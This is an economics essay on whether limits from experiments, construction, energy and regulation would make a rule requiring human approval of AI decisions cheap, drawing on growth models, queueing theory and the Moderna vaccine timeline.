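# Do limits on experiments, construction and energy make human approval of AI decisions cheap?

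## The claim and the restriction it defends

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that assists people and does not act on its decisions without their consent. The standard example is a route planner, which ranks routes across town and leaves the choice to the driver. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to restrict advanced AI to this role, mostly as an alternative to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do virtually any task a person can. The usual objection is that this restriction would slow economic growth. Under full automation, where machines can do every task and need no human approval, an economy should grow faster than one where machines must wait for approval, possibly much faster.

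One defense of requiring human approval of AI decisions is that the work would have to pause anyway. Experiments take time to run, factories and power plants take time to build, and permits take time to get. If these waits determine how fast the work proceeds, a person could review an AI system's decisions during them, and requiring approval would reduce output only a little. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what a person would have to approve.

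### What tool AI proposals ask for

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that argues against tool AI, the independent researcher Gwern traces the term to Holden Karnofsky, who used it in 2011. Karnofsky says that a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximize a chosen quantity, given the data. The tool then shows a person that action, its likely consequences and the next-best options, while the agent carries the action out.

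Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, made the case for the current campaign at a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2024. According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he promised an inspiring future with tool AI and called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) makes the case in much more detail in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay he last revised in March 2025. He objects to systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He would allow an auction bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and a Go program, which is capable but narrow. He would also allow systems with two of the three features, under heavier management.

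Aguirre's chapter *Engineering the future* defines control as two requirements. First, people must stay centrally involved and not delegate "key important decisions". Second, when a system acts autonomously, its makers must guarantee limits on what it can do, stating the probability of failure and justifying that figure. Aguirre therefore does not require human approval for every act.

The approval rule, which requires a person to approve an AI system's decision before it takes effect, is stricter than that. Its burden is also easier to estimate, but it depends almost entirely on how much work one approval covers, which the rule doesn't specify. One approval could cover a single computer command or the design of a whole factory.

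Aguirre, a proponent of the restriction, writes that "we may lose surprisingly little" under it. His reasons are that people have barely begun to use the AI they already have, that narrow systems are already superhuman at their own tasks, and that good tools would speed up the work of millions of existing scientists and engineers. None of these reasons concerns experiments, construction or energy. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost".

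The "Augmented Growth" scenario in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* goes further, describing an economic boom in which people stay in the loop for most tasks. It is a planning exercise, so it gives no independent reason to think that human control and fast growth go together.

### The economic objection

Gwern's case against tool AI starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. Suppose the human step takes a share *h* of the original time, and machines come to do everything else *s* times faster. The whole process runs 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times as fast as before. However large *s* becomes, that figure never passes 1/*h*. Gwern's essay gives the example of high-frequency trading, where if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, the trading algorithm can never run more than twice as fast as it does now.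 As the machine gets faster, the person takes up a larger share of the remaining time, and a firm gains more by removing the person.

Gwern adds that the person may stop being useful. In advanced chess, where a human and a program play as a team, the human partners at first helped a good deal by choosing among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, their mistakes increasingly decided games. The US Air Force had trouble recruiting enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Gwern sees signs that operational pressure was turning those it had into rubber stamps. This worry is separate from how much of a burden approval is, since approval could be easy because nobody is really checking.

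The essay's second argument is about intelligence. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to run next will tend to learn better than one that cannot. An approval rule need not forbid these choices, but it would if each one counted as a decision needing consent.

Much of Gwern's argument concerns competition, but the reply that appeals to physical limits on growth addresses only the loss of total output. A trading firm that is a millisecond late may lose the whole trade to a rival while the economy as a whole loses almost nothing. The pressure on each firm to drop the human can therefore be strong even if approval reduces total output very little. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a commercial pressure on the AI companies themselves, which are trying to build agents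 because it makes business sense and users want them.

### What RAND's model puts at stake

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), published by the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, is the most direct attempt to put a number on that loss. It compares two deliberately extreme economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only makes people more productive. In Agent World, AI systems work and do research on their own and can multiply.

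Output in Tool World is *Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65, where *K* is physical capital, *A* the level of technology and *L* the number of human workers. In Agent World, *L* becomes *L* + *ωN*, where *N* is the number of AI agents, which grows with the stock of computing hardware, and *ω* is the number of human workers each agent is equivalent to, from 1 to 10. In research, tools raise each human researcher's output by 10 to 90 percent in Tool World, while each agent in Agent World counts as 1 to 20 additional researchers.

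Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain quantities from wide ranges. Agent World grew by 5.8 percent a year on average and Tool World by 2.0 percent, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. The median gap was 2.6 points. By 2045 Agent World's GDP was on average about 3.6 times Tool World's, but a minority of runs with explosive growth raised that average. Steady growth at the mean rates would make Agent World's GDP only about 2.1 times Tool World's after twenty years, and steady growth at the median rates, 4.6 and 2.0 percent, about 1.7 times. In roughly 2 percent of runs, the agents were inefficient and short of compute, and Tool World grew faster by about 0.1 points a year.

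Two other results bear on approval. The gains were heavily concentrated in research. Where agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce growth barely improved, and where they made up 90 percent or more the advantage reached 25 points or more by 2045. Sytsma also put a price on time: bringing forward by one year the date at which agents can start to replicate themselves was worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP in the median case, at a discount rate of 8 percent. A rule that pushed the date back a year would presumably cost something of that order. (On the other side of the ledger, safety benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of GDP, depending on how much a planner dislikes risk, would make up for the whole loss through 2045.)

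Tool World restricts AI more than an approval rule would, because it sets AI labor to zero, so the 3.8-point gap in growth doesn't measure the effect of requiring approval. Suppose an AI system designs a turbine, gets an engineer's signature and then runs the machines that build it. Under an approval rule, that system does the work of many people once the engineer has signed. In Tool World it contributes no labor, and AI can raise output only through better technology. Sytsma calls the slower growth unsurprising, since the model by definition ties Tool World to human population growth. Within the model, then, the gap is at most an upper bound on how much approval would slow growth, and it doesn't show how far below that bound the true figure lies.

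Readers also cannot simply reduce the 3.8-point gap to account for physical limits. In a footnote, Sytsma describes the parameters as already "net" of energy requirements, supply chain limits and infrastructure bottlenecks. Elsewhere in the report, Sytsma writes that the model does not explicitly include energy constraints and assumes that they do not bind through 2045. The second description fits the method better, because Sytsma derived the number of agents per unit of compute from estimates of the human brain's processing power, without using any figure for electricity. Even so, given the footnote, anyone who subtracts an energy limit from the gap may be counting that limit twice.

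### The reply in three premises

Amdahl's law cuts both ways. Imagine a research project that takes 100 days: 90 for the experiment to run, nine for people to analyze the results and one for somebody to approve the next step. Automate the analysis until it takes no time at all. The project now takes 91 days with the approval and 90 without it, so approval costs about 1 percent. The reply to the economic objection generalizes from cases like this one:

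1. Under full automation, experiments, construction, energy supply and regulatory clearance would still cap growth.
2. At that capped pace, people could approve every decision the rule covers in time.
3. Approval would not slow the work that loosens those caps.

If all three hold, dropping the human approval rule and changing nothing else would hardly increase the economy's output.

The argument needs each of them. If nothing else limits growth, there are no existing waits during which approval could happen without adding delay. "In time" covers two ways to fail, since people might be unable to get through all the decisions, or might get through them but answer the urgent ones too late. The limits will also change. If the experiment in the example becomes ten times as fast, it takes nine days, and the same single day of approval adds 11 percent. If approvals delay the invention of faster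 experiments, the loss grows year after year, and measuring how busy the approvers are today would not reveal it.

No single author appears to have combined the three premises. They come from different writers, not all of whom support the conclusion. Tegmark and Aguirre support something close to it, but they argue for it on other grounds.

The claim that growth would stay capped has the most supporters. It is common among economists who build weak-link models, in which the slowest task holds back the rest. Tyler Cowen, and separately Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, emphasize institutions. Sytsma lists the time that real-world experiments take among the reasons why even superintelligent researchers might see diminishing returns. Sytsma also cites Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones for the view that bottlenecks could cap growth even as AI automates research.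 However, one of the bottlenecks they identify is the need for human input, which full automation removes by definition. According to Sytsma, Charles Jones has since argued that growth could become explosive if AI can in effect replicate its own research effort.

The nearest source for the claim that people could keep up is Drexler (2019), *Reframing Superintelligence*, a long technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler separates tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or placing a trade, from strategic ones. He expects people to hand over tactical decisions because speed wins those contests. Strategy leaves time to deliberate, and an AI system that can make excellent decisions can instead offer a person excellent options to choose from. A strategy approved at leisure can also include very fast responses, as American nuclear planning does. This supports requiring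 human approval for a few large decisions, but leaves the many small, fast ones to AI. Drexler's argument also rests on strategic choices seldom being urgent, which would be true even without limits on construction or energy. By contrast, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu treat people's capacity to check what AI produces as the scarce input.

The claim that approval would not slow the loosening of the caps has the least support. Drexler argues that human oversight need not hold up fast, recursive improvement in AI technology, but his argument depends on distinguishing three roles. People who guide research set its goals and judge its results, and people who monitor it watch for trouble. Both can work outside the research loop and need not delay it. People who participate act inside the loop, and he grants that they may slow it down, so the concession applies to anyone who must approve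 each step before it takes effect.

Drexler's argument also covers only basic AI technology, such as algorithms and training methods. He sets aside applications that act directly on the world, which would include a faster laboratory, a cheaper reactor or a quicker way to build a chip factory. Elsewhere in the report he discusses cases closer to these. In engineering design, he counts human oversight as part of the job, since the point is to give people what they want. He notes that law and ethics already require oversight in parts of biomedical research, and that AI tools could direct scarce human attention to the proposals that most need it. Those are reasons to think the delay could be small and sometimes worth having, but he does not estimate how long it would be.

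## What it means for a constraint to bind

Economists say that a constraint binds when loosening it would raise output. The unused part of a limited resource is slack, and the extra output from one more unit of the resource is its shadow price. A resource with slack has a shadow price of zero. For example, if approvers already have idle hours, another hour of their time adds no output. To argue that physical limits make approval cheap is to claim that approval time has slack and will keep it as the economy grows.

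The simplest illustration treats output as the minimum of several inputs:

*Y* = min(capital, energy, experiments, approvals)

Each input is measured by the output it can support. Suppose an economy has enough capital for 130 units of output a year, enough energy for 110, enough experiments for 100 and enough approvals for 1,000. Experiments limit its output to 100. One more unit of experiments would add one unit of output, so experiments have a shadow price of 1, and the other inputs have a shadow price of zero. Output would stay the same if half the approvers quit or if the approval rule were scrapped.

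The binding constraint can change. If laboratories doubled their speed, output would rise only to 110, because energy would then be the limit. Approvals would start to bind only after the other three inputs had all passed 1,000. Two constraints can also tie. If approvals and experiments could each support exactly 100 units, an extra approval would add nothing, but losing one would reduce output by a full unit. So a finding that more approvers wouldn't help doesn't prove that the existing ones have time to spare.

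### Why "nonbinding" is rarely exact

The minimum is too strict because it rules out any substitution between inputs. A more careful review might catch a bad design before it takes up months in a scarce laboratory, so extra approval time can make up for some missing experiments. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. It is zero for the minimum, and when it is below 1, the inputs are poor substitutes for each other.

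Let *P* be the physical input (laboratories, factories and energy together) and *A* the approvals. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, output is

*Y* = 1/(0.5/*P* + 0.5/*A*)

If approvals are ten times as plentiful as the physical input, with *P* = 1 and *A* = 10, output is 1/0.55, or about 1.82. Approvals contribute 0.05 of the 0.55 in the denominator, about 9 percent, so a 1 percent cut in approvals lowers output by only about 0.09 percent. But unlimited approvals would raise output to 2, a gain of 10 percent.

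The answer changes a lot with the elasticity. Keeping equal weights and ten times as many approvals as physical input gives:

| Elasticity of substitution | Loss from 1% fewer approvals | Loss from half as many approvals | Gain from unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the minimum) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.005% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.09% | 8% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 0.32% | 21% | 214% |

Equal weights probably overstate the effect of the approval rule, since they imply that half of all income would go to approvers if the two inputs were equally plentiful. If approvals have a weight of 5 percent instead, at an elasticity of 0.5, the gain from unlimited approvals falls from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent. So approval can be a binding constraint even when unlimited approvals would bring little gain, but showing that the gain is small requires an elasticity and a weight as well as a count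 of idle approvers.

### Throughput, delay and the critical path

A throughput limit caps how many decisions people can handle in a given time, while delay is how long one decision waits for an answer. An office that receives ten designs a month and clears ten a month is keeping up, even if each design spends three months there. More staff would shorten the wait if designs are queuing for a free reviewer, but not if the three months are a fixed notice period.

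Throughput and delay are connected because queues lengthen quickly as slack runs out. If a reviewer can decide ten cases a day on average, and arrivals and handling times are both random, the standard queueing formula gives an average time from arrival to decision of 1/(10 − arrivals per day) days. That is a fifth of a day with five arrivals a day, a full day with nine, and ten days with 9.9, though the reviewer keeps up in every case. Some of the slack in approval time therefore keeps answers quick, and a government that cut approvers to the bare number needed for throughput would create long waits.

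How much an approval delays a project depends on where in the project it falls. Suppose a factory needs 36 months of physical work and one approval that takes three months. If building can't start until the approval arrives, the project takes 39 months, and approval accounts for 8 percent of the total. Now suppose the approval is for the software that will run the production line, which is ready in month 20 but isn't needed until month 30. The approval arrives in month 23, so the factory still opens on time.

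In project planning, the critical path is the chain of steps that sets the finishing date. The software is not on this path and has ten months of spare time. A 12-month approval would delay the opening by two months, as would four three-month approvals in a row.

Waiting for approval can delay a project even when the physical work is long, because the decision about what to build usually comes before that work and sits on the critical path. A company could start work at its own risk while it waits, but that work may be wasted if the approver refuses. If the early work can't be undone, the decision has taken effect before it is approved, which is what an approval rule is supposed to prevent.

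### Total cost and growth

An approval rule can bind without reducing output much. A shadow price measures the effect of one more unit, while the total loss from a rule is the difference between output without it and output with it, including whatever the approvers would otherwise have produced. Suppose, in the example with the minimum, that approvals could support 95 units of output and experiments 100. Approvals would bind, and an extra one would add a full unit of output, but abolishing the rule would raise output only from 95 to 100, about 5 percent.

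The effect of approval also depends on whether it lowers the level of output or its growth rate. In an economy that grows by 5 percent a year, running three months behind schedule lowers output by about 1.2 percent, and the gap stays at that percentage. If approval instead cuts growth from 5 percent to 4.9 percent, the loss is only 0.1 percent in the first year, but it passes 1.2 percent after about 13 years, reaches nearly 5 percent after 50, and keeps growing. A delay lowers the growth rate when it recurs at each step of the economy's expansion, for example when each factory must wait for approval before it can make machines for the next one.

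### Weak links and the limits on growth

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, models growth under such constraints by dividing production into tasks. Within a task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so the task's output is *aK* + *bL*, where *K* and *L* are the capital and labor assigned to it and *a* and *b* are their productivities at that task. Firms automate a task when machines become the cheaper way to do it. The tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution below 1, which makes each one a weak link, and total output stays finite even if output from most tasks is infinite.

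The latest version, from March 2026, sets the elasticity at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many earlier studies that favors 0.3 for the elasticity between capital and labor, and two more recent papers with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper bounds on the elasticity between tasks, since firms in the data could also respond by automating more tasks. They also cite the share of income paid to computers in US private business, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. An elasticity below 1 predicts such a fall, because as an input becomes plentiful, its price falls faster than its quantity grows. The evidence makes a value below 1 quite believable for the economy as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence about approvals and laboratories in particular.

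The model gives a simple formula for abundance. If a set of tasks accounts for a share *s* of GDP, making it infinitely productive multiplies GDP by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by just under 1 percent at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also apply the formula to all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. Unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by 18 percent at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50 percent at 0.5, and would more than triple it at 0.75.

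The same formula gives the 10 percent gain in the approvals example, where approvals account for 9 percent of the value of output. If approving AI decisions took up 2 percent of GDP, unlimited approvals would add no more than unlimited software would. This is good support for the claim that approval is cheap, but it describes an economy at one moment. As machines make everything else plentiful, the work left to people takes a growing share of income. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives choosing which hypothesis to test as an example of work that people still have to do however fast computers become. In the two-input example, a tenfold rise in *P* with no change in *A* raises the share of approvals from 9 to 50 percent, and unlimited approvals would then double output.

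To see how growth might unfold, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research, which in turn speeds up automation. They run the model with two different rates of machine improvement. If AI continues the historical pattern of US private business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. (Slides that Jones presented in May 2026 show slightly faster growth in both cases.)

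In Jones and Tonetti's model, income explodes only if machines eventually take over every essential task. When they reserve 3 percent of tasks for people forever, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at those tasks. A rule requiring human approval would reserve a task in this way. In the slower simulation, the reserved tasks make no visible difference for 75 years. In the faster one, they determine whether income explodes within a few decades. So the model supports the claim that approval costs little income if growth stays modest, but gives a good reason to doubt it if growth takes off.

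Past automation raises a similar worry. Jones and Tonetti ask what would have happened if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at tasks they already did. They estimate that at least 87 percent of productivity growth (the growth in output that more capital and labor don't explain) through 2023 would have disappeared. That freeze would have left people doing about two-thirds of tasks, though, and an approval rule might reserve far fewer for them. The estimate is also shaky, because it relies on ChatGPT's judgment of which tasks were automated when. Halving the resulting rate of automation shrinks the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improve from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

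### What the critics dispute

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a blog post about the January draft of the paper, lists several things the model leaves out. New ideas in the model raise productivity across all tasks, but real companies would aim their research at the tasks that hold them back. The model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. Its parameters come from decades of data and may not stay fixed if AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work. The model also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow through investment, unlike the slow-growing human workforce.

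These changes would speed up growth more than they would increase the supply of approvals, because a digital worker can't give an approval that the law reserves for a person. If the critics are right, physical limits will loosen sooner than Jones and Tonetti expect, and approvals could start to bind sooner too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, cites a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation moves fast enough. An approval rule would keep one task from being automated.

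Another objection in the blog post supports the rule. In the model, people and machines are pure substitutes within each task, so better machines never make a person better at a task that people still do. In practice people often work with AI, and a reviewer with good tools could probably get through many more decisions. Jones and Tonetti chose the 0.5 percent rate of human improvement by introspection, and it could easily be too low for the task of approving decisions.

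Nor does a reserved task have to bind soon. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives an upper bound on research capacity when computing power is unlimited but people must still do some of the tasks:

maximum capacity = *L* × (1 − *α*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*))

Here *L* is human research labor and 1 − *α* is the share of tasks that only people can do. At an elasticity of 0.3, reserving 10 percent of tasks for people caps capacity at about 27 times what the same researchers could achieve without automation, and reserving 1 percent caps it at about 720 times. The caps are this high partly because people can move from the automated tasks to the few that remain. If approval is a small share of the work, capacity could grow a great deal before approval limited it.

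### Can a law make approval a bottleneck?

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo divides work in an economy with AGI into bottleneck work, which growth depends on, and supplementary work, called "accessory" work in the July 2025 draft. Work is a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. It is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. Restrepo suggests "decision making" as a possible bottleneck and judicial work as possibly supplementary, and human approval of AI decisions resembles both.

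Restrepo's main result is that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, after which output grows as fast as computing power (faster, if AI also does science). The proof assumes that machines can do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing power. This assumption fails if the law requires a person's approval. Machines might judge a proposal perfectly well, but no amount of computing power would make their approval legally valid.

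Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, works out what an infinite cost would do. Bara is writing about physical tasks that robots can't manage, but the same mathematics fits a legal restriction. With an elasticity of exactly 1, output grows at the rate

(1 − *β*) × growth of computing power + *β* × growth of human work

where *β* is the weight of the human task and growth in human work includes improvements in productivity. Suppose computing power grows by 20 percent a year, approvals don't grow at all, and their weight is 2 percent. Output then grows by 19.6 percent a year. Approval still counts as a bottleneck under Restrepo's definition, because one more approval becomes ever more valuable, but growth hardly slows. With an elasticity below 1, the same fixed supply of approvals would eventually stop growth altogether. The label "bottleneck" alone therefore doesn't say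 how much a rule costs.

A law that requires human approval can turn approval into a bottleneck, but whether it does depends largely on how much work each approval covers. If that amount is fixed, output can't keep growing unless the number of approvals grows too. Approval doesn't limit output if people can approve larger and larger projects and still have time to spare.

Existing laws differ in whether the human work they require grows with the business. *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026) describes a Rhode Island rule that requires grocery stores to run at least one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts, so a store that wants more machines must eventually hire more cashiers. In medicine, another of Rinehart's examples, a doctor must make the final diagnosis even if an AI system has summarized all the evidence, so the work grows with the number of patients. Company officers, by contrast,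 must certify regulatory filings, and one certification can cover a very large company.

Making each decision larger reduces the number of approvals, but the approver then checks a smaller part of what each approval covers. A rule that let one person approve an entire industry's plans for the year would add almost no delay, but it would do little to keep people in control.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that human checking is becoming the binding constraint even where no law requires it. In their model, the cost of automating work keeps falling, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time and experience. They also expect pressure on the supply of skilled checkers, because automating junior jobs removes the work through which people learn to check. This directly challenges the claim that approval time has slack.

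The same model also implies that GDP statistics could overstate the cost of an approval rule. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy AI systems that nobody has properly verified, because the firms keep the gains while other people bear much of the risk. This would raise measured output, but some of the output would be defective or unwanted, so a rule that stopped it would reduce GDP by more than it reduced real value. The argument is theoretical, and how much output would be worthless in this way is an open question.

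Approvers' pay could be some evidence of whether approval binds. In Restrepo's model, once machines can do a type of work and computing power is plentiful, wages for that work can't stay above the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker. An approval rule blocks that replacement, so if approvals became scarce, approvers' pay could rise far above the cost of having a machine check the same decision. High pay alone wouldn't prove that approval binds, since licensing can also raise wages by keeping qualified people out.

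## How fast experiments can go

Experiments were the scarcest input in the example with the minimum, as they often are in biology and medicine. Cells take days or weeks to grow in culture, animal studies can take months, and a study of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years takes about ten years. A more intelligent researcher has to wait just as long. The waits also add up, because researchers often need one result before deciding what to test next.

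### Rounds and parallel tests

Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest of 64 doses that works, knows that the highest one does, and needs a month for each test. If it tests one dose at a time, it can halve the remaining range every month and finish in six months. With seven tests a month, it can cut the range to an eighth each time and finish in two months. With 63 tests at once, it finishes in one month, and more tests wouldn't make it faster. Running tests in parallel therefore saves time but needs many more tests, in this case 63 instead of six to finish six times as fast.

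If a project has *n* rounds of experiments that each take time *e*, and a person takes time *a* to approve each round before it starts, the project takes *n*(*e* + *a*). Approval therefore lengthens the project by the fraction *a*/*e*, however many rounds there are. A one-day approval adds about 3 percent to a series of month-long experiments and doubles the length of a series of day-long ones.

The reviewer can't avoid that delay by approving the next dose while an experiment is still running, because the dose depends on that experiment's result. But the reviewer can approve the search method in advance ("always test the middle of the remaining range"), which covers all six rounds with one decision. Clinical trials already work roughly this way. Regulators and ethics committees approve a protocol before the trial starts, and the protocol often specifies when researchers will look at the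 data and what would make them stop early. This only works if people can foresee the possible results. Research is partly meant to produce surprises, and a surprising result would need a new approval.

### Amodei's limits and Benjamin Jones's ceiling

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, asks how much faster science would go with millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners and work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists five things that would hold them back:

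- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals, hardware and other people
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theories outnumber the experiments that could choose between them
- systems too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead
- laws, habits and the duty not to harm people
- the laws of physics

He guesses that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He is very skeptical that it could make 100 years of progress in one, because too many animal experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years. He thinks that each line of research needs a minimum number of rounds of experiments, each with a minimum length, but that a great many lines can proceed at once. When rounds are long, waiting a day for approval matters little, but ten or 100 times as many projects would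 bring reviewers ten or 100 times as many decisions.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives the idea a formula. (He is an economist at Northwestern University, not the Charles Jones of the weak-link model.) He treats research as many tasks, some done by machines and some by people, and progress as an average of the output at each task. A parameter *θ* sets the kind of average. At *θ* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, in which the weakest inputs count most, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *θ*) = 0.5. Suppose machines take a share *s* of the research budget and become *λ* times as productive at the tasks they already do. Research then speeds up by a factor of

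(1 − *s*(1 − *λ*^(−*b*)))^(−1/*b*), where *b* = *θ*/(*θ* − 1)

Jones takes *s*, the share of research spending that doesn't go to labor, to be about one-third. At *θ* = −1, machines ten times better make research 1.7 times as fast, machines 100 times better make it twice as fast, and infinitely good machines make it 2.25 times as fast. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and equipment and facilities such as telescopes, centrifuges and buildings account for the rest, even infinitely good AI speeds up research by only 44 percent.

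The limit on research speed rises quickly when AI also takes over tasks that people do. If infinitely capable machines did a quarter of today's human research tasks in addition to the tasks machines already do, research could go up to four times as fast, and if they did 90 percent, up to 225 times. A tenfold speedup would require them to take over about half.

These ceilings are higher than Charles Jones and Tonetti's would be at the same elasticity, because Benjamin Jones's model lets a laboratory move money from tasks that have become cheap to those that haven't, without changing prices. He defends that assumption by noting that research is only about 3 percent of the economy. The assumption probably makes the model too optimistic about experiments that have to run in sequence. Doubling the budget of a six-month mouse study pays for more mice, but the study still takes six months.

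The model also gives a rough estimate of how much human approval slows research. Suppose that experiments and other work that AI can't improve take 30 percent of a research budget, and that everything else becomes infinitely productive. At *θ* = −1, research can go at most 1/0.3², or about 11, times as fast. If a rule reserves another 2 percent of the original budget for human approval, the ceiling falls to 1/0.32², or 9.8, a loss of 12 percent. In a field with no such work, the 2 percent for approval would be the only limit on research speed. Slow experiments therefore make approval much less of a drag on research, but it still lowers the ceiling because money spent on reviewers could have paid for more experiments.

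The evidence that *θ* is about −1 comes from an earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated *θ* for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimates were negative in every field, with a median of about −1. The study compared teams with different people, not laboratories with different machines, so it is indirect evidence about AI. Jones also points out that a computer can take a minute to invert a large matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. This example is persuasive about machines that do one task superbly, but less so about machines that take over most tasks at once, and Jones agrees that the share of tasks matters more.

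### A vaccine and an ordinary drug

The timeline of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is a good example because the company could design the vaccine almost immediately. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on January 11, 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the vaccine's sequence two days later. They could do so because of years of earlier work on coronaviruses and messenger RNA vaccines, which this timeline doesn't include.

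| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the sequence | January 11 to 13 | 2 | 0.6% |
| Making and checking the first doses | January 13 to March 16 | 63 | 18% |
| Early trials, until the final trial began | March 16 to July 27 | 133 | 39% |
| Final trial, until the application | July 27 to November 30 | 126 | 37% |
| Review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | November 30 to December 18 | 18 | 5% |

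The FDA's review took 18 of 342 days. The agency also had to clear the first trial, which it did on March 4, nine days after Moderna shipped the vials. Counting all nine days as waiting would raise the human share to 27 days, about 8 percent. (Human rules also shaped the length of the trials themselves, so this is a narrow count of waiting for decisions.)

Requiring human approval of AI decisions would barely have delayed authorization. If an AI system had chosen the sequence and a person had taken a day to approve it, authorization would have come on day 343, about 0.3 percent later. The trials and the authorization already required human consent.

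The final trial shows why parallel testing helps only up to a point. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people and waited for enough of them to catch the disease, with 196 cases in the main analysis. Enrolling more people would have produced those cases sooner, but it would not have shortened two other waits. Participants got two doses 28 days apart, and the FDA wanted at least half of them followed for two months after the second dose. Together, those waits come to about 89 days, or 70 percent of the trial's length.

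Amodei argues that regulators should have approved the COVID vaccines in about two months instead of nine. Two months is less than the 89 days, so regulators would have had to accept less evidence about side effects and lasting protection, or a different kind of trial. People could have chosen either, but a faster researcher couldn't have gotten the same evidence in that time.

Most drugs take far longer. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, analyzed drug programs from 2011 to 2020 and found that they took an average of 10.5 years to get from the first human trial to US approval. Trials took 9.2 of those years and regulatory review took 1.3, or about 12 percent. The FDA aims to review a standard new drug application within about a year of submission, and a priority one within about eight months.

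Moderna's trials were therefore about 13 times as fast as the average drug's and its review about 26 times as fast. The comparison overstates the vaccine's speed, because it received only an emergency authorization in 2020 and didn't get full approval until January 2022. Even so, it shows that much of the usual decade isn't biologically necessary. Moderna overlapped the stages of its trials, the US government paid for manufacturing before anyone knew the results, and the disease was spreading fast enough to produce cases quickly. Amodei adds that many trials are slow because they have to measure the effects of drugs that barely work, and that a smaller study can be enough to show that a drug with a large effect works.

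For an ordinary drug, taking an extra month to approve an AI system's choice of compound would add less than 1 percent to the 10.5 years. If trials and review both ran at Moderna's speed, the same month would add about 11 percent.

### Getting by with fewer experiments

The argument that experiments will hold research back depends on researchers continuing to need about as many rounds of experiments as they do now. A better researcher might choose more informative tests, learn more from each, or predict some results without testing. Amodei expects cell experiments, and perhaps simulations, to replace some animal studies and reduce the number of rounds in human trials. His main historical example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method adapted from a bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about parts of that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. He concludes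 that what they lacked was insight, and that discoveries of this kind could come at least ten times as fast.

The CRISPR example probably overstates the case. Biologists also had many ideas that looked just as good but failed, and they usually needed experiments to find out which ones worked, even if CRISPR looks in hindsight like an obvious idea that somebody only had to think of.

Drug design gives some evidence that AI can speed up early experiments and some that human trials remain slow. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to choose disease targets and design molecules, says it makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules in a typical program and reaches a candidate for further testing in 12 to 18 months, compared with two and a half to four years by traditional methods. Its best-known drug, rentosertib, is for a disease that scars the lungs. It took about 18 months to get from target to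 candidate, then entered human trials like any other drug. In the mid-stage trial, whose results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, but the trial ran from 2023 into 2024 because it took time to find and enroll them.

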